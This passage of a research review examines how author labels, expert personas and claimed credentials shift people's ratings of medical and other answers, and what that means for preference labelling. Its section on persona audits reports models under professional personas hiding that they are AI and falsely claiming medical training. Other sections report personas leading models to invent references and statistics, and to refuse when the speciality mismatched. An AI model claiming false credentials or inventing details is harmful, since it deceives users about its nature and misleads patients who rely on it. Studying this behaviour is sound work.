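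For correctness, by contrast, STIKO's name raised ratings significantly above those for the unlabelled text, and ChatGPT's name lowered them significantly. An expert label can therefore make the same statements seem truer without clearly making them more convincing. This is a concern for preference labelling because raters may have to judge the correctness of medical answers they can't check. However, the effects were small, with the labels accounting for about 5% of the variation in correctness ratings and 2% in strength ratings.

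Adding ChatGPT as a co-author removed much of STIKO's advantage. The joint label scored significantly below STIKO alone on both measures and was not significantly better than ChatGPT alone. The gap between STIKO and ChatGPT was wider among people who trusted STIKO, which suggests that they were responding to this particular committee's reputation. An unnamed cardiologist has no such reputation, so the label "written by a cardiologist" might have a smaller effect.

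### Medical advice from a doctor or a chatbot

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two experiments with 1,050 and 1,230 participants. Everyone read the same four exchanges, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the replies and a physician had edited them. The stated author was a physician, an AI, or a physician working with AI.

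In the first experiment, participants rated the advice 0.28 standard deviations more reliable and 0.27 more empathetic under the physician label than under the AI label. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader from the physician group would rate the advice more reliable than a random reader from the AI group about 58% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a source part of 0.3 would produce a similar share of votes. The comparison is rough because the 58% comes from two people rating one answer each, while the Bradley-Terry model describes one person choosing between two answers.

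The labels made no difference to how easy participants found the advice to understand. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, whose sample was representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. A likely reason is that readers can tell from the text whether they understand it but not whether it is reliable, so the label has more influence on their judgment of reliability. Reis and colleagues suggest instead that people see clarity as a technical matter, where an AI can do as well as a doctor. On either explanation, author labels should affect clarity ratings less than reliability ratings.

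Participants in the second experiment were also less willing to follow the advice when an AI had supposedly been involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. But they were about equally likely to save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies (19.3% in the physician group and 18.5% in the AI group). Saving a link is more a sign of curiosity than of trust, so this doesn't contradict the ratings, but it does show that a label that changes how people rate an answer may not change what they do.

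The physician label had a similar effect in the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, who varied the real and the stated author independently. Besides empathy, participants gave four ratings on five-point scales. The group averages imply that the physician label added 0.36 points to trust, 0.30 to how much participants would like a doctor to respond this way, 0.28 to how good the response was, and 0.19 to the quality of its information. The rating of how good the response was is probably closest to a preference label.

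On the same four ratings, ChatGPT's replies scored 0.82 to 0.99 points higher than the physicians' replies, averaged across labels. When every reply carried its true label, ChatGPT's replies scored 3.66 for how good they were and the physicians' scored 2.95, so the label narrowed the gap but left most of it. A physician label would matter more between two answers of similar quality, which may be common when both come from the same model. These figures depend on the study's heavy and uneven exclusions.

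### When raters guess the author

*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect. In the study, 43 licensed Swedish clinicians, nearly all of them psychologists, compared pairs of replies giving advice on mental health and relationships. In each pair, one reply came from an expert in a newspaper's advice column and the other from GPT-4, with no author shown. The clinicians rated both replies, chose the better one and guessed who had written each. In 93.55% of cases, they preferred the reply they believed an expert had written, although their guesses were no better than chance (45% correct).

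The clinicians' beliefs about who wrote each reply were not randomly assigned, so their choices don't establish that even professionals choose almost entirely by author. Clinicians may have credited experts with the replies they already liked. Some feature of the text, such as a warm tone, could also have led them both to like a reply and to guess that an expert wrote it.

The size of the gaps suggests that much of the association arose because clinicians inferred the author from the reply itself. They rated replies they attributed to experts 4.12 out of 5 for emotional empathy and the others 2.42, a gap of 1.70 points. In the study by Ruben and colleagues, a randomly assigned physician label raised empathy ratings by only 0.30 points on a scale of the same length. The two studies used different raters and texts, but this seems unlikely to explain a more than fivefold difference. The gap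 was also twice as large for emotional empathy as for scientific quality (0.82 points), as one would expect if clinicians assumed that the colder reply came from the AI.

People also don't always prefer the text they believe is human. *Too Good to Be Real?* describes a 2026 comparison in which 100 annotators judged AI answers against real answers from an online platform. When the AI had answered without special instructions, they judged its answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. The annotators made both judgments on the same screen, so one may have influenced the other. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, three of four annotators preferred a machine's replies when the questions were emotional, even though a human author might seem to have the greatest advantage there.

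The clinicians' study is still valuable because it resembles expert preference labelling more closely than the other medical studies do. Its raters had professional training and compared two answers to the same question. Randomly assigning author labels to the same pairs would show how much of the 93.55% is a source effect.

### Calling an AI a specialist

A developer who doesn't want to falsely claim that a human wrote an answer might still describe the model as a medical specialist. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) tested whether this makes its advice more credible. They assigned 1,502 American adults to read advice from a registered nurse, from ChatGPT, or from an "AI nurse", described as a custom system trained on medical data. The three scenarios were about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, deciding whether to go to the emergency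 room with chest discomfort, and freezing eggs to preserve fertility.

In the first two scenarios, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at an average of 3.53 on a five-point scale, ChatGPT's at 3.21 and the AI nurse's at 3.13. The specialist description gave the AI no advantage, and the difference between the two AIs could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated the AI nurse no more competent than ChatGPT. Teigen and colleagues likewise found no significant gain from describing an AI as trained on data from the field, though in a much smaller sample.

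Liu and Zhang did find that people had, on average, a more favourable attitude to a professional model than to a general one. Participants first read about either the benefits or the risks of medical chatbots. They then read a report from an earlier user who had found the system better or worse than expected. The system was either DocAI, designed for medical consultation, or ChatAI, designed for general use. Nearly all of DocAI's advantage came from people who had read about risks and then a report that the system was better than expected. In that group, DocAI led by 1.21 points on a seven-point scale. In the other three groups, its advantage was small or not significant.

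The two results are compatible. Landrum's participants could read the advice, whereas Liu and Zhang's never saw an answer and had little to judge by except the description and the user's report. The specialist label seems to have mattered mainly where it helped explain other favourable information about the system, and a preference rater can judge the answer itself. Another possible explanation, which Landrum and colleagues raise, is that people already know and trust ChatGPT, while the AI nurse was unfamiliar. They also suggest that participants might have noticed the specialisation more if they had seen both systems side by side. But Liu and Zhang's participants also saw only one system each, so the lack of a side-by-side comparison can't be the whole explanation.

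The content of the advice mattered about as much as the human nurse label. Landrum and colleagues gave half the participants advice that matched common expectations and the other half accurate but surprising advice, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The surprising advice scored 0.34 points lower on credibility overall, 0.20 lower in the low-risk scenario and 0.48 lower in the high-risk one.

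There was no sign that the nurse's label reduced this penalty, as it should have if readers had relied on her expertise to judge whether surprising advice was right. Readers found her more credible than the AI sources by about the same amount whether or not the advice was surprising. Lay raters may mark down correct medical answers that sound wrong, and naming a qualified author may not correct the problem.

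### Faulty arguments

Surprising advice looks questionable to readers, but in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the problem was a flaw in the reasoning that readers could miss. Participants read a short introduction to logical fallacies before rating the logical accuracy of news comments. One comment argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should keep to the tradition.

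On a five-point scale, participants gave the fallacious comments these average ratings:

| Stated author | Rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No author stated | 2.40 |

Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. Compared with that average, comments containing a fallacy scored about 1.44 points lower without a label and about 0.49 points lower with a human label, so the human label reduced the penalty for bad reasoning by roughly two-thirds.

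The asymmetry makes sense if a human label leads people to check less. Readers who check a sound argument and readers who take it on trust will probably rate it similarly, and their ratings will differ only when the argument has a fault. Consistent with this, participants in the two groups with mainly human authors took about 25 minutes on average, while the others took about 28. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman's account of persuasion would predict the same thing. However, the total time can't show which comments people read less carefully.

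Participants did not notice that they were judging less well. Those who saw author labels were about equally confident in their ratings of sound and fallacious comments, whoever the stated author was. Only the group without labels was less confident about fallacious comments than about sound ones (3.82 against 3.93). A developer therefore couldn't rely on raters' confidence to find ratings distorted by an author's name.

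The two labels for joint work both mentioned a human and an AI but had very different effects. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants what the labels meant, people took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas refined by a person. Ratings varied with whose ideas participants thought they were reading. Answers labeled as joint work by STIKO and ChatGPT benefited much less from having a human author, perhaps because readers expect a vaccination committee to do its own writing.

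These results need some caution because the shift of nearly a full point on a five-point scale is much larger than the 0.2 to 0.4 points in the medical studies, even though the label gave no information about expertise. Unlabelled comments also scored slightly below comments labelled as AI, which is odd because people reading a news site would normally expect the comments to come from humans. Half the comments were fallacious and participants knew that the study was about fallacies, which may have made participants who saw no reassuring label unusually suspicious. If so, an ordinary rating task would show a smaller effect.

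A human label also seems to help a text less when its faults are easy to see. One of the styles in Haverals and Martin's experiment was a lipogram, which in this case had to avoid the letter "e". GPT-4's version used the letter nine times. It was chosen as the better example of the style by 12 of the 31 people who saw it correctly labeled, but by only 6 of the 33 who saw it under Queneau's name. These numbers are too small to show that the famous name hurt, but there is no sign that it helped. People can check for an "e" by looking, whereas even expert annotators disagree considerably about the fallacies in the comments that Nahar and colleagues used.

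### Experiments that found no effect

Other experiments have changed the stated author and found almost no effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all four messages. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some read that it was a policy expert, and some saw no author. They rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

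The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The increase was 1.04 points smaller under the AI label than under the policy expert's label (95% confidence interval: 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger). The AI label and no label differed by only 0.11 points. Participants noticed the labels, since 94.6% of the AI group and 89.3% of the human group believed them.

These people were rating unfamiliar policies, and the persuasion research described earlier suggests that sources matter most when readers know little. The null result is therefore evidence against the idea that lay readers always defer to experts. The choice of outcome can't fully explain the result, because the labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people judged the message to be.

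Two features of the design may have reduced the effect of the author labels. Gallegos and colleagues compared an expert human with an expert AI but did not test a non-expert. They also told GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsement in the messages, so readers may have had less need of an expert label. If so, an author label might matter less on a well-referenced medical answer than on one without references.

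The second null result comes from *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), in which 254 people each read one of two very short stories by Claude. One group saw the story credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", another saw it credited to Claude, "an AI system specialized in creative writing", and a third saw no author line. The average of four ratings, including creativity and enjoyment, was 4.72 out of 7 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of these differences was significant.

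The study was too small to rule out effects like those in the medical experiments. With about 80 people per label, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more, and the physician label in the study by Reis and colleagues had an effect of 0.28. The human-labelled stories scored about 0.26 standard deviations above the unlabelled ones, a difference that could equally be chance or a source effect of the usual size.

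The labels did change how long readers thought the story had taken to write. They estimated about 148 minutes for the human and about six for Claude. Readers who thought the story had taken longer also enjoyed it more, even among those who knew that the author was an AI. This is a correlation, and enjoying the story may have led people to imagine more work. Readers of the unlabelled story estimated 75 minutes, about half the human figure but 12 times the AI one, so many of them probably assumed a human author.

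Readers who see no label can make different assumptions about who wrote an answer. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of the people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Paid preference raters usually know they are judging AI models, so adding an "AI" label might change nothing for them, while a physician label would contradict what they already believe.

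### Choices between two answers

Most of the experiments so far asked people to rate one text at a time. When people choose between two texts with different labels, the labels can decide the choice directly. The clearest example is the 13.7-point swing towards human labels in Haverals and Martin's study. The swing varied between styles, from 33 points for a passage built on the sense of touch to 12 points for Cockney dialect, and it reversed for the lipogram. With about 30 people judging each style under each label, much of this variation could be chance.

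Zhu and colleagues tested three tasks that are closer to what chat models do. People chose between human and AI texts that rephrased a passage, summarised one or argued for a position. Correct labels raised the human texts' scores by 33% for rephrasing, 35% for summaries and 26% for persuasion, compared with unlabelled pairs. AI texts also gained when they were wrongly labelled as human. The effect was therefore not limited to literature, where readers might reasonably care who wrote a text.

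A field experiment with answers to popular questions found an effect in the same direction. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) showed people the answers and told a random half whether a human or an AI had written each one. People generally preferred the AI's answers, but the preference was significantly weaker among those who were told. The labels in all three of these studies contrasted humans with AI, so the studies don't measure how many votes an author would gain over another human author by having a credential.

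### Why the results differ

Topic explains some of the variation in results. Human expert labels had an advantage over AI labels in every medical experiment that assigned labels at random, while the studies of policy messages and short fiction found no reliable effect. But Teigen and colleagues found that human labels also helped on financial and political questions, so labels matter outside health too. Their political argument came from a conversation about a made-up situation, and participants predicted how a character would react. Gallegos's participants reported their own opinions, which may be harder to change with a label.

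What people are asked to rate seems to matter at least as much. Within single experiments using identical texts, labels changed ratings of reliability but not of clarity, and changed ratings of trust more than ratings of information quality. A plausible reason is that knowing the author helps readers judge whether to trust advice but not whether it is easy to follow. An overall preference combines these judgments, so a label's effect on it will depend on which ones the rater has in mind when choosing.

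The third explanation is that a label's effect depends on whether readers can judge the content for themselves. The contrast between hidden fallacies and an obvious letter "e" supports this, as does the theory of two routes to persuasion. However, the nurse's label helped no more with surprising advice than with familiar advice, and the policy labels had no effect on readers with little prior knowledge. Difficulty in judging an answer probably makes a source effect possible but does not guarantee one.

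A small average effect can also hide opposite reactions in different people. Todasco and Cesare found that people with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend a story by a human than one by Claude, while people with a high opinion showed no such difference. Landrum and colleagues found that participants who were sceptical of doctors rated the AI nurse as more competent than other participants did. The same label could therefore bias one company's preference data and barely affect another's, depending on which raters each company hired.

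None of these samples closely resembles the people who do specialist preference labelling. Most participants were members of the public rating a single text without guidelines, often on behalf of an imagined patient. Training can reverse people's judgments of content. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, readers with a graduate degree in creative writing preferred human excerpts to excerpts from ordinarily prompted AI by almost eight to one on writing quality, while general readers preferred the AI excerpts by odds of 1.8 to 1.

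Labels may also affect trained raters differently, but it is not obvious whether the effect would be stronger or weaker. A cardiologist can check advice about beta-blockers and so relies less on a credential, but may also respect a colleague's credential more. The Swedish clinicians had the right training and compared two answers but saw no labels, while the participants in the labelled comparisons had no comparable training. A swap experiment with medical answers and physicians as raters would test how trained raters respond to labels.

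## Expert personas and claimed credentials in the answer itself

Blind rating hides author labels, but raters still see the effects of an expert persona in the answer itself. A model told "you are a renowned cardiologist" might add a tapering schedule to its answer about beta blockers (content), write "do not discontinue abruptly" instead of "don't stop suddenly" (tone), and add "I tell my own patients the same" (self-description). Only the remark about patients claims a credential, so if raters prefer the persona answer, that doesn't show that they trusted the claim. If they rate it the same as an answer written without the persona, its content may still be better, with the tone having lowered its rating.

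### How often models hide that they are AI

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) audited sixteen open-weight models. Each model played a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner and a classical musician. For comparison, it also answered with no instruction and as an ordinary AI assistant. Diep asked the same four questions in every conversation, starting with how the model had acquired its knowledge. Each model had 50 conversations in each of the six conditions, for a total of 19,200 responses.

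The models acknowledged being an AI in over 99% of responses under the two neutral conditions, but in only 36.2% under the professional personas. The rate was 60.1% for the financial adviser and 24.0% for the neurosurgeon, falling to 3.8% for the neurosurgeon on the first question alone. Some models falsely claimed to have attended medical school and completed surgical residencies.

The wording of the prompts may partly explain the difference between professions. The neurosurgeon prompt mentioned renown, 25 years of experience and top medical centres, while the financial adviser prompt mentioned only having helped hundreds of clients. Models also differed a lot in how often they acknowledged being an AI, and size was a poor predictor of this. An AI judge classified the responses. Diep also labelled 177 of them and agreed with the judge on 168.

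The audit shows that a model's honesty about itself under neutral instructions is a poor guide to what it will say in a professional role. The rates don't show how often a rater would see an invented career in ordinary answers, because Diep asked about the source of the model's expertise. A patient's question about beta-blockers is unlikely to prompt the model to discuss its education. Also, a response that didn't mention being an AI didn't necessarily claim to be human.

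In a second experiment with 12,800 responses, Diep kept the neurosurgeon persona and added one sentence: "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly." The rate at which models acknowledged being an AI rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. The models could therefore keep the role and still admit to being an AI, but many did so only when the prompt specifically allowed it.

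### Whether personas make answers more accurate

A claimed credential would be less misleading if the persona made the model more accurate. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested this on six language models. They wrote an expert persona for each of the eight categories of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that an AI judge scores out of ten. Detailed personas raised scores in five categories: writing, role-play, reasoning, information extraction, and science and engineering. The largest gains were 0.65 points in extraction and 0.60 in science and engineering. Scores fell by 0.65 in coding, 0.20 in the humanities and 0.10 in mathematics.

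On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the personas lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the long one. Longer personas thus raised the judge's scores the most but also reduced accuracy the most.

Two of the paper's examples suggest why. One model was asked to write an email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a financial report. Without a persona it wrote a short, plain request, which scored 7. With a writing persona it added a subject line, a courteous opening and three numbered points for comment, and scored 9. Another model was asked for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but miscounted the outcomes as a mathematics expert. Hu and colleagues note that the science persona likewise gave the model no new facts, but led it to structure its answers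 as the judge expected.

The judge caught the dice error and gave that answer 1.5 out of 10. A lay rater could probably catch it too, but might not notice an equally serious error about heart drugs. The persona's better presentation would then raise the answer's rating without the mistake lowering it.

Expert personas do not always lower accuracy. Researchers at Wharton's Generative AI Labs gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly demanding ones from another. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, expert personas in most cases did no better than no persona. Even matching the expert to the subject made little difference. Asking the models to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six, so the models did respond to the roles. Some models refused to answer when the persona had the wrong speciality, in certain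 cases more than 10 times in 25 attempts.

The two teams used different models and questions, which may explain why only one found a clear loss. Hu and colleagues also report larger losses in models trained more heavily to follow system instructions. Neither set of results gives raters a reason to think an answer is more likely to be correct because the model played an expert.

### Greater depth and more invented detail

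Multiple-choice tests don't measure much of what raters see in a written answer. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared full answers from eight models. They took real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, and made a second version of each that removed the role but kept the task and its constraints. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns, and an AI judge compared the answers on one quality at a time.

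For the six models with available judgments, the persona's answers won 66% to 76% of comparisons on expert depth and 60% to 67% on whether the answer was complete and usable. They won only 22% to 36% on avoiding fabrication. The judge counted names, figures or references given without support as fabrication, but did not check whether they were false.

In the Bradley-Terry model, winning 66% to 76% of votes corresponds to a score gap of about 0.7 to 1.1, several times the 0.2 assumed for the cardiologist's credential. But the judge had instructions not to reward persona-style framing, so the gap comes mainly from the answers' content. If people also value depth, a persona could win many votes even if its claimed career doesn't influence them.

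One of the paper's examples shows how much a role can change an answer's content. When a user asked for a way to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, the model gave a generic data-science procedure. After the researchers added "as a data scientist", it warned that the large amounts of fluid usually given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. In another example, a model writing a heart-failure guideline as a cardiologist gave more expert detail than it did without the persona, but it also invented a reference.

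The evidence that personas increase fabrication is weaker than it appears from the win rates. When the judge scored each answer separately, the differences were small, and two of the eight models did no worse with a persona. The overall decline disappeared when Ji and colleagues adjusted for length, so personas seem to cause more fabrication mainly by making answers longer and more detailed. This is still a problem for raters, because they receive the longer answer with its unsupported details.

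In the largest Qwen model, 7.3% of the persona's responses failed the fabrication check. Unsupported statistics accounted for about a third of these failures, and named people or institutions for a quarter. A rater might easily take such details for signs of expertise. When three people scored 100 pairs with the same checklists, they agreed closely with the AI judge on depth but only moderately on fabrication.

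The benefits also varied by model and by judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no depth from a persona, and its answers became less complete. Whether personas made answers more correct depended on which AI model was judging. All eight models became worse at following explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. The share of answers that met every such instruction fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. A simple program checked whether answers followed these instructions, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Answers written with a persona might lose some votes if careful raters notice a broken word limit.

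### Therapist, friend and default answers

The comparisons so far used AI judges or answer keys, and people may weigh the same changes differently. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate answers to Reddit posts from users who were upset or wanted advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post as a licensed therapist, as a close friend, and without a persona. Each of 94 American adults read one post with all three answers in random order. They didn't know which persona, if any, GPT-5.6 had been given for each answer, or that an AI had written the answers.

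The three versions received almost the same average helpfulness rating on a scale from 0 to 4: 2.78 for the therapist, 2.87 for the friend and 2.73 for the default. Desirability ratings did not differ significantly either. The friend scored 0.10 points higher than the therapist on helpfulness, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.27. The therapist is therefore unlikely to have an advantage as large as the 0.28 points that a physician label added in the study by Ruben and colleagues, although that study used a different rating on a different five-point scale.

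The instruction to the model mentioned the therapist's licence, but the answers did not have to. Participants identified the persona correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, which means many did not recognise the therapist. The persona may have changed the content and tone of the answers without making it clear to raters that they were reading a therapist's advice. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignore a therapist's licence.

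The personas did change the content of the answers. Two AI judges scored about 9,000 answers and found that the therapist persona offered other ways of seeing the situation more often than the default did. The friend persona agreed more often with the user's own interpretation, including their moral judgment of other people. Chi and colleagues worry that such agreement could reinforce a distressed person's view of events, but they did not measure later effects on people.

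Lay raters often missed this difference even though the researchers asked them to look for it. By majority vote, they detected 18 of the 30 instances of agreement that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. The two annotators often disagreed about this quality too, so it is hard to judge even with training. Answers with equal helpfulness ratings can therefore differ in ways that a clinician would care about, and preference labels based on those ratings would not train the model to favor the therapist's approach over the friend's.

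### Scientific and conscientious chatbots

*The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) compared a scientific chatbot with a friendly one. The 57 participants went through a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health. The scientific chatbot used technical terms and statistics and referred to medical experts, while the friendly one used informal language, humour and emojis. Both gave the same information, including one false statement, and linked to pages with the correct facts.

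There was no significant difference between the scientific and friendly chatbots in how often participants agreed with the chatbot, how many questions they answered correctly, how much they trusted it or how satisfied they were. Average satisfaction on an 11-point scale was 7.57 for the scientific chatbot and 7.79 for the friendly one. In a separate check, people had usually described the scientific version as a health expert, so its style suggested expertise.

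With fewer than 30 people per version, however, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 standard deviations or more. The physician label in the study by Reis and colleagues had an effect of 0.28. Degachi and colleagues did find that participants opened the source pages more often with the friendly chatbot. But two-thirds of participants clicked no link, and four people opened source pages more than 20 times each, so this result depends heavily on a few people.

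A larger study found strong effects, but its chatbots also gave different amounts of information. Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, had GPT-4 rewrite answers about a trip to Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film. Each version was high or low in one of five personality traits. The 190 participants each saw versions for a single trait and rated the credibility of the information from 1 to 7:

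| Trait | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 |

All the differences except the one for openness were statistically significant. The 1.72-point gap for conscientiousness is much larger than any effect of a physician label in the medical experiments, but much of it could come from differences in the answers' content. The conscientious answers averaged 208 words and the careless ones 141. The conscientious recipe gave exact quantities and timings, while the careless one had instructions like "chop up a few cloves" of garlic. Byeon and colleagues found no separate effect of word count, but they did not adjust for how much useful detail each answer contained.

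Preferring the exact recipe is reasonable, since it is easier to cook from. An expert persona might likewise win votes by leading the model to take more care. The results also suggest that sounding sociable differs from sounding credible, because the extraverted chatbot lost credibility while the agreeable one gained it.

### An official voice among health workers

For *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) interviewed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, and showed them mock-ups of four chatbots that gave the same advice in different styles. One gave plain information, one cited what most local health workers do, one told stories about a fellow worker, and one cited Health Department guidelines in formal language. The chatbots also had different names and pictures, so the study partly tested author labels.

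Each worker saw the four chatbots side by side in two pairs and chose one from each pair. She then read four exchanges, some with wrong advice, and said whether she would follow the advice in each. The advice counts below combine routine and difficult questions and are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Chatbot | Comparisons won | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
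| Fellow worker's story | 53 of 61 | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 |
| What most workers do | 36 of 61 | 23 of 29 | 20 of 29 |
| Plain information | 22 of 61 | 21 of 25 | 18 of 33 |
| Health Department | 11 of 61 | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 |

The official voice was the least popular, but the workers were much better at rejecting its mistakes. When the advice came through a fellow worker's stories, they followed nearly all of it, right or wrong. A model trained on these choices would have learned to use the voice that most often led people to accept wrong advice.

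Wadhwa and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices, which scored the Health Department chatbot 0.7 below the plain one. Since the advice was the same, this is a negative source effect. But the figure is only a rough summary. The Health Department chatbot lost every direct comparison with the plain one, and the plain one lost every comparison with the chatbot that cited most workers. If a single scale fit these choices, the Health Department chatbot would have lost almost every comparison with the chatbot that cited most workers, but it won 41% of them.

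In interviews, workers said that the formal style made them slow down and compare the advice with their training. Persuasion research would suggest the opposite, since people often trust an authoritative source instead of checking what it says. One likely reason for the difference is that these workers already knew many of the answers. The Health Department is also their employer, not just an expert. One worker recalled a supervisor scolding her in front of 15 colleagues over a typing error, and several found the official chatbot too strict.

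The fellow worker's story was also a source cue, with claims such as "Radhika, an ASHA in your area, said" (ASHA is the workers' job title). On how to persuade a reluctant family, a colleague from a nearby village may well seem more expert than an official. The study therefore shows that people don't always prefer the most senior source, and that the one they prefer can be more dangerous, but it doesn't show that claims of expertise put raters off.

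### Advice that makes a chatbot sound like a doctor

Raters can also infer from advice alone that it comes from a professional. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 adults in Bangalore conversations between patients and two chatbots. Both chatbots asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis of a cold, a child's viral diarrhoea or a tension headache. One then recommended the treatment in clinical guidelines, such as rest and fluids for a cold, while the other recommended an unnecessary treatment common in India, such as antibiotics.

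Neither chatbot claimed to be a doctor, but one participant said the overprescribing chatbot "sounds more like a doctor" because it named a big medicine. Others called it smarter or more empathetic, even though the researchers had swapped the surrounding dialogue between the two chatbots for different participants. The treatment advice seems to have made the chatbot with the worse answer sound more expert.

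Overall, 54% of participants preferred the overprescribing chatbot on at least two of the three illnesses, which was not significantly different from an even split. But 72% of people with no education beyond grade 12 preferred it, compared with 36% of those with a degree. Participants compared two answers and said which advice they would accept, a task close to preference labelling. The same pair of answers could therefore receive opposite majority labels depending on whom a developer hired.

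More people preferred the guideline advice when it came with a short explanation. Raghunath and colleagues showed another 100 people the same overprescribing chatbot next to one that gave the guideline treatment and briefly said why the usual treatment was unsuitable. For the cold, it explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. In this group, 85% preferred the guideline advice, compared with 46% in the first group. Some participants still preferred the shorter, more decisive answer because their own doctors never had time to explain.

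### The claim on its own

None of these experiments had people choose between two answers that differed only in a first-person credential. In each one, the persona also changed the content or tone, or it was unclear whether the answer stated a profession. The health-worker study kept the advice the same but changed the wording along with the name and picture. The 0.2 for the cardiologist's opening line is therefore still an assumption.

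The effect of labeling an answer's author as an expert may not predict the effect of claiming expertise in the answer itself. When the interface says a physician wrote the answer, the claim appears to have outside support, which it lacks when it is made only in the answer. Some raters might mark the answer down because they think the claim is false, while others might give the answer somewhat more authority, so an experiment would need to record what raters believed about the author.

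Researchers could use Diep's permission sentence to study a more natural case. They could give a model the same persona with and without the sentence, and ask it where its advice comes from. In some answers the model would describe an invented career, and in others it would admit to being an AI. But the sentence might also change the rest of the answer.

### Answers that say they come from an AI

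A model can also give the opposite cue by telling the user that it is only an AI. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence on how people rate such answers. It reanalyses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people talked to chatbots and rated up to four models' answers to the same message from 1 to 100. Of the human ratings in this section, these are the closest to preference labels for training, because people rated real answers to their own requests.

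The researchers counted phrases that refuse a request or identify the writer as an AI. They compared answers to the same message, adjusting for the model, the order on screen and other features of the text, such as length. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of these phrases was associated with a rating 2.14 points lower, while the same increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. Both differences are small compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst answers to a message.

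The measure behind the 2.14-point difference combines disclaimers with refusals, so the difference can't be attributed to admitting to being an AI. "As an AI, I can't give medical advice" doesn't help the patient, and a low rating for it mostly reflects that lack of help. "I'm an AI, not a doctor", followed by complete advice on tapering, includes a disclaimer but still answers the question. Disclaimers and refusals often appeared together in chatbots of that period, so a regression on their combined frequency can't separate their effects.

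Two other results suggest that refusals account for much of the penalty. Phrases expressing caution had almost no association with ratings (0.05 points), so people did not generally rate answers lower for being careful. The penalty for refusals and disclaimers was also smaller in conversations about controversial topics, where people may have expected a chatbot to hold back. When people compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, the penalty was 0.81 points, which rules out differences between models as the cause but doesn't separate the effect of refusals from that of disclaimers.

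An experiment could add "I'm an AI, not a doctor" to one of two identical, complete answers. Comparing both this version and the one that falsely claims to be from a cardiologist with the same neutral answer would show whether raters reward the false claim, punish the true one, or do both. If raters preferred the neutral answer to the one with the honest disclosure, preference labels would discourage disclosure even though no false credential had misled the raters.

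## Confident wording and citations as signs of expertise

An answer can sound expert without claiming any expertise. "Don't stop the beta-blocker suddenly, because your heart rate can rebound" sounds more knowledgeable than "It might be better not to stop suddenly, though I'm not sure", and links to three cardiology papers make either version look better researched. Hiding author labels and banning credential claims would leave both confident wording and citations in place. These cues are also harder to assess than a claimed career, because a chatbot's claim to have worked on a ward for 20 years is always false, while its confidence may be justified and its references may be real.

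### Errors missed in assertive answers

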